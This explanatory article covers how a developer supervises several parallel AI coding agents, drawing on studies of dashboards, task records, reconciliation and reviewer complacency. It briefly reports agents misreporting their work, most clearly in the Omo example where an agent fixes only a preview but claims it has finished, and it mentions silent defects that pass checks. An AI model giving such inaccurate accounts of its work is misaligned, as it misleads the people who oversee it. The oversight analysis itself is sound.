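**Planner.** The developer pastes in the tickets, which are short task descriptions, and attaches the code and any specifications. A language model then looks for tasks that should not run at the same time, either because one needs the other's result or because both change the same file. In the paper's example, a developer, Amelia, has five tickets. Two of them, page numbering and a data export, change the same file, so the planner schedules them one after the other. A third asks for tests of how an import tool retries after an error, so it has to wait until another agent has built the retries.

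The planner draws these links as a graph and arranges the tickets on a timeline of two rounds for three agents. A ticket in the second round can start as soon as Amelia has reviewed the work it depends on, even if other agents are still working on the first round. She asks whether adding a fourth agent would finish the work sooner, and the planner replies that it would still take two rounds. The planner also marks the page-numbering session with a star, because the export can start when that session finishes. Once Amelia accepts the plan, the planner gives her a start command and an opening instruction for each agent. Each agent works in its own copy of the project.

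**Log.** Every two seconds, a background program checks for new messages between Amelia and the agents. It stores the work at three levels of detail:

- the full record of messages and actions
- a "session memory" of medium length, with the context, decisions, progress and interventions
- a one-line summary for the dashboard

A smaller language model writes the two shorter versions, so nobody has to interrupt an agent to ask for a recap. The session memory can also serve as background for a later session.

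The dashboard refreshes about every 2.5 seconds and sorts tickets into three columns: done, running now and next. Each running ticket has a card that shows a one-line summary and the files the agent has touched. A language model reads the full records for signs that the developer should step in. When it finds long inactivity, an error or a request for input, the card turns yellow, blinks and shows the agent's question or a one-line explanation. A link on the card opens the agent's terminal, where Amelia answers.

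When an agent reports that it has finished, its card turns green and prompts Ines to check the result. The ticket moves to "done" only when she confirms it. Yellow covers three problems, and every yellow card blinks, even when a delay would matter little. Ines would want a card with a background question not to blink until she reaches a breakpoint.

### The experiment with 16 developers

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers at their company. Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on one small project with the tool and up to 20 minutes on another without it. One project was a dating app and the other was a shopping app. Each project had six tickets, of which two changed the same file, two depended on each other, and two were independent. One of the six also required a product decision.

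Half the participants used the tool first, and each project appeared equally often with and without it. Without the tool, participants used Copilot as usual. They could ask it for a plan, open several sessions, create separate copies of the project and keep notes.

| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
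| Most agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Understood how tasks depended on each other | 3.44 | 5.50 |
| Noticed when an agent finished, stalled or needed input | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Found it an effort to keep track of every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Found that switching sessions disrupted their focus | 4.50 | 2.69 |
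| Felt in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

From the fifth row down, the figures are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7. All the differences except those in the last three rows were statistically significant, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. A few more results fell just short of significance after the correction, including how well participants knew what each agent was working on.

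Fourteen participants completed all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it. Throughput rose by 63%, more than the number of completed tickets did, because participants also needed less time. Those who completed everything in both projects took 12.4 minutes with the tool and 15.9 without, or about 28% more tickets per minute with it. The others must have gained considerably more, so the tool may help most when someone would otherwise get stuck.

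### Which part of the tool helped?

Participants used the planner, log and dashboard together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Long and colleagues looked for clues by comparing individuals. Participants whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most also tended to have the largest gains in tickets completed (a correlation of 0.55) and throughput (0.62). Larger improvements in monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient (0.62), but not reliably with getting more done.

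This evidence is weak because it comes from only 16 people and several correlations, but the planner plausibly produced most of the extra tickets. Two agents that edit the same file can create work that no status display prevents. Of the eight participants who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking Copilot which tasks shared files. Ines can ask the same question before she launches anything, with or without a dashboard.

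The planner may also explain part of the rise in the number of agents, because its default plan uses three. Participants with the tool watched a five-minute video about it and the five PILOT practices, so they had some training in supervision that participants who started without the tool did not.

Politeness may have raised the ratings, because participants judged their colleagues' tool in person and were asked to think aloud as they filled in the questionnaire. Long and colleagues also did not count the events participants missed or measure how long agents waited. Participants' ratings could not reflect events they never noticed, so a rating of 6.19 does not mean that they saw nearly everything. The ticket counts are more reliable, because researchers checked them against the code and the screen recordings.

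Fifteen of the sixteen participants rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced in parallel work. An experienced supervisor who already separates tasks carefully may gain less. Everyone also had three screens, so the dashboard could stay visible on one. On a laptop, it would often be behind another window. Olsen and Wood's participants kept fewer robots moving when they had to scroll around a smaller screen, so the dashboard may help less on a laptop.

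The biggest limitation for Ines is that nobody had to review code or merge changes. Researchers checked only that the reported changes existed, not how good they were. At the measured rates, a ticket took 3.7 minutes without the tool and 2.2 with it. If each ticket then needed 5 minutes of review, the totals would be 8.7 and 7.2 minutes, and the gain in throughput would shrink from 63% to about 20%. It would shrink further if people took longer to review code because they had followed its development less closely.

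### Losing touch with the work

Several participants described that problem. Two said that without the tool, they had refreshed their memory of each agent's work every time they switched sessions. ParallelPilot removed much of this effort, and one participant described the result as "giving up my internal representation". Another admitted to "not thinking as hard". A third felt inclined to keep moving through the plan and less likely to question an agent or inspect its work closely.

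This may be why noticing improved so much while control did not. Ines can see from a yellow card that an agent needs her, but to redirect it she has to know what it has tried and whether its approach makes sense. Nine participants found the output equally easy to verify in both conditions, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without it. Fourteen still preferred ParallelPilot to their current setup.

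The remarks come from short interviews, and Long and colleagues did not test how well anyone understood the code. Twenty minutes is also too short to show what happens when people return to a project after a week. But the concern is consistent with the experiment with agents' recommendations, in which people mostly followed the option the agent favoured. If Ines reads only summaries, she has little basis for disagreeing with them.

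Long and colleagues suggest giving developers a short path from an agent's status to the evidence behind it. An engineering manager they interviewed checks whether an agent is making progress and taking a sensible approach, as the manager would with junior staff. For Ines, this means keeping her focus task's session open and using the dashboard for the other tasks.

### Showing progress across many projects

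*Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows how much work remains, which a state alone does not show. Each project has a row with a percentage and a progress bar. An agent drafts a checklist for the project and weights each item. When another agent finishes a task, it files a "receipt" with the result, the supporting files, any obstacle and the next step.

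In one example, test runs make up 30% of a project, and 30 runs are planned. A receipt raises the number of completed runs from 17 to 23, which moves the project from 58.4% to 64.4% complete. The software accepts a receipt only if its items are on the checklist and its files are in the project and match their recorded fingerprints. The dark parts of the bar show progress backed by receipts, while the light parts show an agent's earlier estimates, with their dates.

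This separation is worth copying, because a single bar would make a guess look as solid as a measurement. But the fingerprint shows only that a file hasn't changed, and an agent could still have miscounted the runs. The percentages also depend on the weights. One hardware project stood at 25% although all 30 component checks had passed, because the team still had to integrate and test the whole. With a different checklist, it might have looked almost finished.

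Ye and colleagues began using the system in September 2026, and about 30 members of their laboratory now use it. In one workspace of 36 projects, ten were blocked or waiting for a decision. The group uses the system to review overnight work and to return to projects after time away, but has not yet compared it with an ordinary project table. The system would be excessive for Ines's three sessions.

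Other research from 2026 provides little evidence about which display works best. Long and colleagues cite three week-long trials of DoubleAgents, a tool that helps people organise events, in which support for monitoring agents reduced review effort and saved time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers who mostly delegated small tasks. They could choose whether to watch an agent live, and small results were easier to review afterwards. A supervisor with similar tasks may need only a list of finished and blocked sessions.

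### What current products show

Several products now offer an overview of agent sessions. The comparison below relies on their makers' documentation and support forums, and the details change from month to month.

| Product | What the overview shows | How it alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Zellij (2026), a program for managing terminal windows | An inbox of agents sorted into working, done, needs you and error | Icon in the system tray and desktop notifications |
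| Anthropic's Claude Code | Sessions grouped into ready for review, needs input, working and completed | A notification when a session needs input, finishes or fails, while the overview is open |
| OpenAI's *Codex app features* | Each task's plan, sources, files and summary in a sidebar | A notification when a task finishes or needs approval, by default only while the app is in the background |
| Cursor | Indicators for working, waiting for the user and done | Sound, desktop notifications, and phone notifications when an agent finishes, needs input or is ready for review |
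| GitHub's Copilot | A list of sessions, with a log, the tokens used and the length of each | The page on managing sessions lists none |

None of these descriptions includes a state for a stalled agent, but GitHub's figures can help Ines spot one. If a session gets longer while its token count stays the same, the agent is probably waiting for a command to finish. If the count keeps climbing without new commits, the agent may be repeating the same steps. The log can then show what the agent is doing. According to GitHub's *Introducing the agents tab in your repository* (2026), the log groups similar tool calls, which makes it quicker to read.

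An overview can also leave sessions out. Claude Code's overview doesn't list subagents separately, and it omits sessions open in other terminal windows until the user sends them to the background. Its "completed" group includes failed and stopped sessions as well as finished ones, and collapses rows that don't fit on the screen. Ines should look through that group before assuming that everything in it succeeded.

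In the Cursor forum thread *Agent completion notifications are difficult to find*, Ron_Hillel reported trouble finding finished agents in collapsed workspace lists. Cursor's staff replied that they were working on an inbox for agents that need attention. Zellij already has such an inbox, where Ines can reply to an agent from its preview, dismiss an entry or mute an agent. The label she gives an agent also appears in its notifications. Muting removes urgent alerts as well as trivial ones, so she should mute only agents that can safely wait.

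By default, the Codex app sends notifications only when it is in the background. If Ines is reading one task in the app when another needs approval, she gets no notification. She can change the setting to "always", but she will then also get notifications about completed tasks, which she would rather see in a digest. Claude Code labels its notifications as "needs input" or "completed", so she can write a small script that passes on the first kind and holds the second.

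Phone alerts matter when the supervisor is away from her desk. Cursor can show the status of agents on a phone's lock screen. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications* that requests were too easy to miss in the mobile app, where a small approval button could be the only sign that a task had stopped.

If Ines uses agents from only one company, she can start with that company's overview and add time limits to commands that tend to hang. If she uses agents from several companies, each company's overview would show only some of them. Zellij can list them together because it manages the terminals they run in. VS Code's *Agent sessions and where agents run* describes a sidebar that combines sessions on the user's computer with those in the cloud. She could also build her own page, since Claude Code can export the state of every session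 and what each one is waiting for, but she would have to keep the page working as the products changed.

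## Keeping a record of tasks and returning to them

A dashboard lists sessions, but a session can finish, crash or drop off the screen before Ines has decided what to do with its work, and she may forget that she started it. She needs a task list that does not depend on any session, and a quick way to resume a task she left hours or days ago.

### What people lose

Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes having more than 50 threads open on some days. He switched context each time he steered, corrected, tested or approved work, and by the end of the week he felt as if he had spent it in meetings. He complains of exhaustion, not lost work, but nobody can keep track of that many threads from memory alone. Other people describe losing track of a session, a question an agent asked, the reason for a task or its result.

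In February 2026, Willison (2026) lost a whole feature that he knew he had had the day before. He could not find the branch, cloud machine or copy of the project that held it. He had built it in a temporary folder, and the code disappeared when his computer crashed, but he recovered it from Claude Code's session logs. Duthu spent hours looking for sessions he had opened days earlier. One was in a different repository, under a name he had never changed, among forty terminal tabs. Helper agents made the search harder because the session he wanted was a single row listed below the many reviewers it had started.

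Someone who finds the right session may still not know what the agent needs from them. A commenter on Product Hunt, a site for launching software, describes coming back to half-finished work after half an hour and not knowing what decision the agent was waiting for. The commenter now tells agents to write down, after each major step, what they did and what they will do next.

People forget the reason for a task more slowly. After two or three days away, the developer behind slhck.info (2026) may not remember which branches he considered or why he chose one direction over another. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. Someone asks an agent to keep line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF of a worksheet, then goes to a meeting. The agent fixes only the preview but reports that it has finished. A person who has forgotten the request cannot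 tell what is missing. Groth's sessions also lost context over time, and their only connection was Groth himself, who copied bug reports between them. When Osmani loses track of how far he can trust a session, he rereads everything it has produced.

Finished results get lost too. In *Your Agent Sessions Are Disappearing*, Haldar describes using Claude Code for research, writing and administration as well as programming. His conclusions and decisions end up scattered across hundreds of sessions. He compares this to browser history, where he remembers seeing something useful but can't find it again.

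### What these reports can show

These posts are good evidence that all four kinds of loss happen, but not of how often. None of the writers says how many tasks they launched, so a rate of loss can't be calculated. They also describe only the losses they noticed. Willison went looking for the feature because he remembered it, but someone who has completely forgotten a task won't write a post about it. The writers also run unusually many agents, and some have something to sell. Duthu's employer makes tools for merging code, and Hapuarachchi and Edwards build software for returning to agents' work.

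Jozefiak cites a broader survey of 1,488 US workers by the consulting firm BCG. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced "AI brain fry". But that question was about fatigue, and people can be tired without losing track of their tasks.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail*, sampled 600 public agent-written pull requests that projects had not merged. No person had meaningfully responded to 228 of them before they closed, and another 142 duplicated work in an existing pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found no visible reason for the decision in 117. The owners may have forgotten some of these pull requests, or they may have decided deliberately and explained the decision elsewhere, but someone who finds one a month later cannot tell which happened.

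### Why people lose the thread

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) argues that goals are ordinary memories that fade and compete, and that the most active goal at a given moment directs what a person does. Older theories of problem solving often assumed that the mind stores goals in a stack, so that finishing one goal automatically brings back the one before it.

Old goals linger in memory and interfere with new ones. Before a new goal can guide what a person does, it has to become stronger than the strongest old one, which takes a moment of attention. By the time the person wants to return to the earlier goal, it has usually become weaker than more recent ones, so they need a cue they associate with it. The cue has to be present both when the person leaves the goal, to form the association, and when they return, to revive the goal.

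The formula ln(n/√T), introduced earlier for the strength of a goal, can illustrate this. Suppose Ines has called the next sentence of her document to mind 6 times in 9 seconds when an agent interrupts her. The goal's strength is ln(6/3) = 0.69. After 40 seconds with the agent, it has fallen to ln(6/7) = −0.15. By then, she also has a newer goal. She decided 16 seconds ago to check a deletion and has called that to mind 5 times, so its strength is ln(5/4) = 0.22. She will probably keep thinking about the deletion unless a cue, such as the half-written sentence, adds about 0.4 to the strength of the older goal. Trafton and colleagues consider the formula reasonable for up to a few tens of seconds, so it should not be applied to much longer interruptions, such as a weekend.

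In *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), 96 students planned tank missions in a computer simulation that repeatedly switched them to another task for 30 to 45 seconds. They took 3.8 seconds to act after each interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between ordinary actions. Before each switch, they had a warning of two, four, six or eight seconds, during which half the students could still see the mission and the others saw a blank screen. Students who could see the mission resumed reliably faster only when the warning lasted eight seconds. This is weak evidence that visible cues help, because the difference seemed to come from slower returns after a blank screen, and it just missed statistical significance when all four warning times were analysed together.

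*Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) provides firmer support, using a puzzle in which people move pieces between pegs. People resumed faster when they could take in visual cues before leaving the puzzle, but changing those cues during the interruption made it harder to recall the goal. Recall was also slower after longer or more complex interruptions.

Agents create all of these difficulties at once. Unlike her design document, an agent's session has changed by the time Ines returns to it. The terminal has scrolled, the file she was reading is different, and the failing test that would have reminded her of the problem now passes. She may also have dealt with four other agents in the meantime.

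### A note before leaving

If the screen can't preserve the cues, Ines can write them down. In *Tasks Interrupted*, Leroy and Glomb (2018) tested a "ready-to-resume" plan, a brief note people write before turning to an interruption. According to the University of Washington (2018), writing the note takes about a minute, and it covers where to resume, what difficulties remain and which actions have to wait. In two experiments with 66 and 44 students, those who wrote a plan before judging a set of résumés remembered more from the résumés and made better decisions about them.

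The plan therefore helped people with the interrupting task, but Leroy and Glomb did not test whether it also helped them when they returned to the first task. For Ines, the tested benefit would be thinking less about the document while she answers an agent's question.

What the note should contain follows from the ways people lose the thread:

- **The goal**, including the reason for it. Without it, she can't tell that an agent has done only half the job.
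- **The last decision**, and why she made it. Otherwise she may reopen the question, or let the agent reverse it.
- **The next step.** People seem to prepare this way naturally. When Trafton and colleagues had participants think aloud, 62% of their preparatory remarks concerned what to do next, and only 38% concerned where things stood.
- **What would change the plan.** An ordinary note can assume that the work will stay as it was, but an agent may make the next step pointless. No experiment has tested this item.

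The next step should name something that will still be there when she returns. In the same experiment, 79% of the remarks referred to something visible on the screen. The name of a test or function makes a better cue than "the error at the bottom of the window". Before leaving the payment tests for a meeting, Ines might write:

*Goal: catch wrong charges before prices change in January. Decided: compare exact amounts, because four tests passed whatever the function returned. Next: check rounding in the partial-refund test. Change of plan: if finance drops partial refunds, delete that test.*

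A note is worth writing only if it saves more time on average than it takes to write. In Trafton and colleagues' first session, the eight-second warning saved participants only four seconds when they resumed. If Ines needs 45 seconds to write a note, it probably won't save her that much after a one-minute approval, and finishing her sentence before she switches is enough. If she leaves a task overnight, a one-in-five chance of saving five minutes makes the note worthwhile, because the average saving is 60 seconds.

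Notes also work better alongside an automatic record. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. In a laboratory study, programmers who had an automatic record of their recent activity completed interrupted tasks twice as often as those who had only notes. One version of the record summarised the activity and the other listed it in order with snippets of code. Both worked well, but programmers strongly preferred the list. Ines can therefore leave the history to software, such as ParallelPilot's run log, and write down only her reasons and intentions, which the software cannot record.

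A familiar place might serve as another cue. Hapuarachchi and Edwards give each project its own room, in the game Minecraft or in a code editor, with the agents' terminals on its walls and desks. They have no evidence yet that this helps anyone but themselves, and they cite an experiment in which returning to the original room did not restore memory. Their planned study will count a return as successful if the person can state the original goal, explain what has changed and give a suitable next instruction. Ines can test her notes the same way. If she reads one the next morning and can't do all three, the note left something out.

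### A record that outlives the chat

A note helps her return to a task only if she remembers that the task exists, so she also needs a record of every task, kept outside the agents' conversations. Hall keeps a table that lists each task with its owner, branch, state, last checkpoint, next decision and the files the agent may change. The version below adds a purpose, an expiry date and a final outcome.

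| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Accountants need a customer list for year-end letters by 18 December | Judging whether the task is still worth doing |
| Owner | Ines | One person has to decide how it ends |
| Branch or output location | Branch "41-customer-export" | Finding the work if the session is gone |
| Current state | Working | Comparison with the dashboard |
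| Next decision | Accept the first version? | Knowing what the task needs from her |
| Expiry date | 16 December | Forcing a decision on forgotten work |
| Final outcome | Empty until the task ends | Merged, rejected or abandoned, with a reason |

A task's owner is always a person, even if a coordinating agent runs the task. An expired task goes back to its owner for a decision instead of being deleted automatically. For a research task, "merged" means somebody has accepted the answer and saved it where others can find it.

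Each task has a number, here 41, which also appears in the names of its sessions, branch and pull request. The number connects the sessions when a task takes more than one. Ines writes the record before she starts the first session, because otherwise the tasks she launches in a hurry will have no record.

Groth uses GitHub for this, describing what the agent has to achieve in an issue, to which the branch and pull request belong. The developer at slhck.info stores a detailed handoff document in the project's repository and links to it from a short summary on Trello, an online task board. The handoff covers the original goal, the work done, the important files, the current state, the next steps and "undocumented gotchas", such as constraints and dead ends that an agent discovered but never recorded in the code. He prefers this to letting the agent compress a long conversation automatically,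 because he can't easily see what gets left out.

Software can update the state, and an agent can draft the handoff, but Ines should enter the outcome herself. A decision queue like Kuhne's can take its entries from the "next decision" field, so Ines doesn't have to maintain two lists.

### One task from launch to outcome

The customer export could go through these stages:

| When | What happens | State | Next decision |
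|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 9:10 | Ines writes the record and starts a session | Working | Accept the first version? |
| Wed 12:40 | The agent asks about blocked customers and proposes to leave them out from 15:00 | Needs you | Include blocked customers? |
| Wed 15:00 | Nobody has answered, so the agent leaves them out and notes the decision | Working | Accept the first version? |
| Wed 16:30 | The agent opens a pull request | To review | Accept the first version? |
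| Thu 10:00 | Ines finds that names with commas spill into the next column, and sends the work back | Working | Accept the corrected version? |
| Thu 18:00 | She shuts down her computer, which ends the session | Failed | Restart or give up? |
| Fri 9:05 | A new session reads the record and handoff, then continues | Working | Accept the corrected version? |
| Fri 10:20 | Ines merges the branch, and the export goes live | Done | None |

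The final entry reads "merged, 11 December". The original session is gone by then, but its reasons and the problem with commas are in the record. If a session survives, Duthu keeps it pinned in his list even after the tests pass, until the change has been approved, merged and deployed, because a late reviewer may still ask for corrections.

If the accountants had told Ines on Thursday that their own software could produce the list, she would have closed the pull request as *rejected* and written down why. Anyone who later had the same idea could find the reason before starting another agent. If she had never reviewed the export, the record would have expired on the 16th. She could then have extended it or marked it *abandoned*. If she abandoned it, she would have stopped any remaining session, saved useful findings and deleted the branch.

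### A daily reconciliation

The record is only as good as its last update. Once a day, Ines compares it with what exists, much as a bookkeeper compares the accounts with the bank statement:

1. A script lists all sessions on her computer and in the cloud, branches with unmerged work, pull requests that are open or closed since the last check, and spending by session.
2. It matches every item to a task number.
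3. Ines looks only at items that don't match and at tasks that have expired.
4. She checks that the number of tasks launched equals the number with an outcome plus the number still open.

The script should take these lists directly from the tools, because an agent that has forgotten a task would leave it out of its own summary.

| Mismatch | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A session has no record | Ines started it in a hurry, or it is another agent's helper | Write a record, link it to the parent task, or stop it |
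| An open task has no session | The session crashed, or it finished unnoticed | Look at the branch and pull request |
| A branch has recent work but no session or pull request | The agent stopped halfway | Resume or abandon the task |
| A pull request has closed but its task is open | Somebody else decided | Enter the outcome and reason |
| Spending belongs to no known task | An agent is running somewhere she hasn't looked | Find it, then record or stop it |

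The spending check can catch agents that the other lists miss, because even a session on a forgotten cloud machine appears on the bill. With a flat-rate subscription, token counts work the same way. Willison's feature had no branch, so none of these checks would have found it through one. Agents should therefore save their work in the recorded place at least once a day, and Ines should keep session logs until the task has an outcome.

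The procedure should take a few minutes when there are only a handful of mismatches. If it regularly takes half an hour, too many tasks are starting without a record.

### Fourteen tasks and eleven outcomes

Suppose Ines launches tasks 34 to 47 between Monday and Friday but skips the daily check. On Friday at 16:00, the record has outcomes for 11 of the 14 tasks: seven merged, two rejected and two abandoned. Tasks 36, 39 and 44 have none. The week's bill is $140, of which $112 was for the 11 finished tasks.

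Task 36 was to resize product images for a Christmas campaign. Its recorded status is "working", but no session is running. The branch has no pull request, and its last commit is from Tuesday at 17:50, just before Ines shut down her computer and lost the session. She reads the purpose field and remembers that the campaign started on Thursday, and a designer tells her that he resized the images by hand. She marks the task, which cost $9, as abandoned and deletes the branch.

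Task 39, calculating tax on orders to Switzerland, is also recorded as "working", but the dashboard shows no such session. The spending report, however, lists $5 for a session on her laptop, with no activity since Wednesday at 11:24. She checks the terminal windows that Claude Code's overview leaves out and finds the agent still waiting to learn whether delivery charges are taxable. She had lost track of the question, so she answers it, sets a new expiry date and leaves the task open.

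Task 44 was to write a clearer message for customers whose card has expired. The task is recorded as "to review", but a colleague who had already fixed the message closed the task's pull request as a duplicate on Thursday. The supervisor had lost track of the result, which cost $14. She marks the task rejected and adds a link to the colleague's version.

The three tasks account for the remaining $28. If another $11 had been left over, she would have had to look for a fifteenth task she had never recorded.

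Of the 14 tasks, seven are now merged, three rejected, three abandoned and one open. Before tracing the missing tasks, Ines might have put the agents' success rate at 64% (seven of eleven). With the outcomes she has now, the rate is 54% (seven of thirteen). Tasks with no recorded outcome are probably less successful than the rest, because people usually notice when a change goes live but not when a session dies.

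A check on Wednesday morning would have found task 36 while the images were still needed, so the designer would not have had to resize them by hand. A check on Thursday morning would have found the tax question a day and a half earlier.

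## Testing whether the arrangement works

By the end of the week, seven of Ines's fourteen tasks were marked "merged". That label shows only that she accepted the work, which she could have done without reading it.

Suppose that over the next month she answers every question within minutes, misses no events and closes every task, but her average review shrinks from 15 minutes to 3. Her dashboard would look better, because she clears the "to review" rows faster when she reads less. Osmani warns that supervisors with too many agents drift into shallow reviews, which no dashboard shows. Being busy feels productive to them until something breaks in production and they discover the problem.

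### Why people check less

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system that usually works. It comes from long stretches without trouble, unlike alarm fatigue, which comes from too many useless alerts. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attribute complacency to people giving less attention to whatever a machine is handling. People also monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as a supervisor of several agents nearly always is.

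Complacency can also make its own effects harder to notice. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a defect, and Ines catches 7 of them when she reads carefully but only 3 when she skims. When she starts skimming, she finds fewer defects, so the agents seem to have improved, which gives her a reason to check even less.

Checking less is sometimes right, though. Suppose a careful reading takes 10 minutes, 2% of changes have a defect, and a later repair takes 3 hours. Reading each change then saves at most 0.02 × 180 = 3.6 minutes on average, so Ines can skim changes like these. If a defect in the payment code would take 30 hours to fix, reading saves up to 36 minutes and is worth doing. The calculation depends on the 2%, which she can estimate only by reading at least a sample carefully.

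Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to check the agents' work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", in which people get little practice at the work but must handle the cases the machine cannot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes the problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer" and proposes measuring how well people oversee agents instead of assuming they do it well.

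### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in another two. In the remaining two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

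They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a bill. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 5 of the 35 cases where a participant's own test exposed the defect, the participant did not realise it.

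Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of the gap is presumably repair time, since people who miss a defect don't spend time fixing it. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62% against 43%), so someone reading carefully could look idle in an activity log.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a hint at most. The 39% rate does not generalise either, because it ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The finding that confidence is a poor guide to whether a review worked probably does generalise.

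### What developers say and what records show

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Sixty-four percent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

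Careful code reviewers did little better, at 61%. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents did worse than those who had not (70% against 43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long the developers had used agents. Ines therefore cannot assume that reading code carefully makes her careful with permission requests. However, quickly approving a familiar, harmless action can be reasonable, and the survey did not establish how many of these approvals were mistakes.

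*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58% of reviewed agent-written pull requests had reviews only from agents. The share was only slightly lower, at 53%, for reviewed human-written pull requests in the same projects. Some maintainers may also have read the code without leaving a comment, which public records would not show.

Other evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or more faults in the code. Each round also takes a lot of work, because a fix may come with unrelated changes. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had to review everything again each time.

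Reviewing habits can also change in either direction. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), which surveyed developers twice, one participant recalled checking facts much more six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether code was correct and secure. Warnings don't guarantee careful review either. Developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* often accepted harmful changes despite them, so Ines has to measure her own reviewing.

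### Strain: oversight, tools and hours

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) coined the phrase "AI brain fry" in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. In their BCG survey, 14% of AI users reported it. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), the question was whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond their cognitive capacity. A single episode would count, so the figure does not mean that one in seven is constantly exhausted. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives rates of 18% for software engineers, 26% for marketing staff and about 9% for managers.

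Three possible causes need separating.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that people whose AI work needed a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort, felt 12% more mental fatigue and had 19% more information overload. This is the most relevant result for Ines, but people who oversee more may also have harder jobs.

**Number of tools.** Respondents reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and much lower productivity with four or more. This does not set a limit of three agents, because Ines could run ten agent sessions in one tool.

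The evidence on working hours is the weakest. Steve Yegge, a programmer and blogger, recommends working with agents for at most four or five hours a day, according to O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt*, but this limit hasn't been measured. Rogelberg also describes an eight-month study by Berkeley researchers at a 200-person technology company, where AI increased workloads and blurred the line between work and free time. Longer, fuller days could tire people even if supervising agents were no harder than other work.

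A laboratory test can measure mental effort without relying on people's own ratings. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured how quickly people reacted to a separate signal while they read code, since reactions slow down when the mind is busy. Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI assistance, and they stayed slower during a later quiz without the AI. The task was understanding code, so the percentage is weak evidence about a day spent supervising several agents.

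In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both.

Duthu felt less frazzled with a dozen largely independent agents than he had with two that needed constant clarification. Jozefiak blames his exhaustion on "a hundred teeny tiny decisions a day". Both accounts suggest that strain depends more on the number of decisions than on the number of sessions, but they come from only two people, and Duthu changed his agents' autonomy and his status view at the same time. Feeling less tired also does not prove that an arrangement works. Duthu left his teammates with more code to review, and a supervisor can save energy either by delegating well or by not reading the agents' work.

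### Seven measures

Ines needs a few numbers that cover noticing, deciding and verifying. Each can improve for the wrong reason.

| Measure | How Ines takes it | How it can improve for the wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to notice | From the logged event until she opens the session | She clicks every banner without reading it |
| Time blocked | From an agent's question until it resumes work | She approves everything, or agents guess instead of asking |
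| Share of alerts that led to action | Alerts after which she answered, corrected or stopped something, divided by all alerts | She raises the threshold until only obvious emergencies get through |
| Missed events found later | Events that first come to light in the daily reconciliation | She stops doing the reconciliation |
| Review time per change | Minutes with the change open, including rereading after corrections | She leaves the window open, or splits one change into five |
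| Defects found after acceptance | Faults reported within two weeks, per 100 accepted changes | Nobody tests the result, or she records faults as new requests |
| Tasks without an outcome | Tasks launched, minus those with an outcome or still legitimately open | She marks everything "abandoned" on Friday |

She should therefore read the numbers together. If time blocked falls but defects rise, she may be answering faster by thinking less. Noticing events sooner is weak evidence on its own that the arrangement works, since ParallelPilot's users noticed far more events without feeling reliably more in control.

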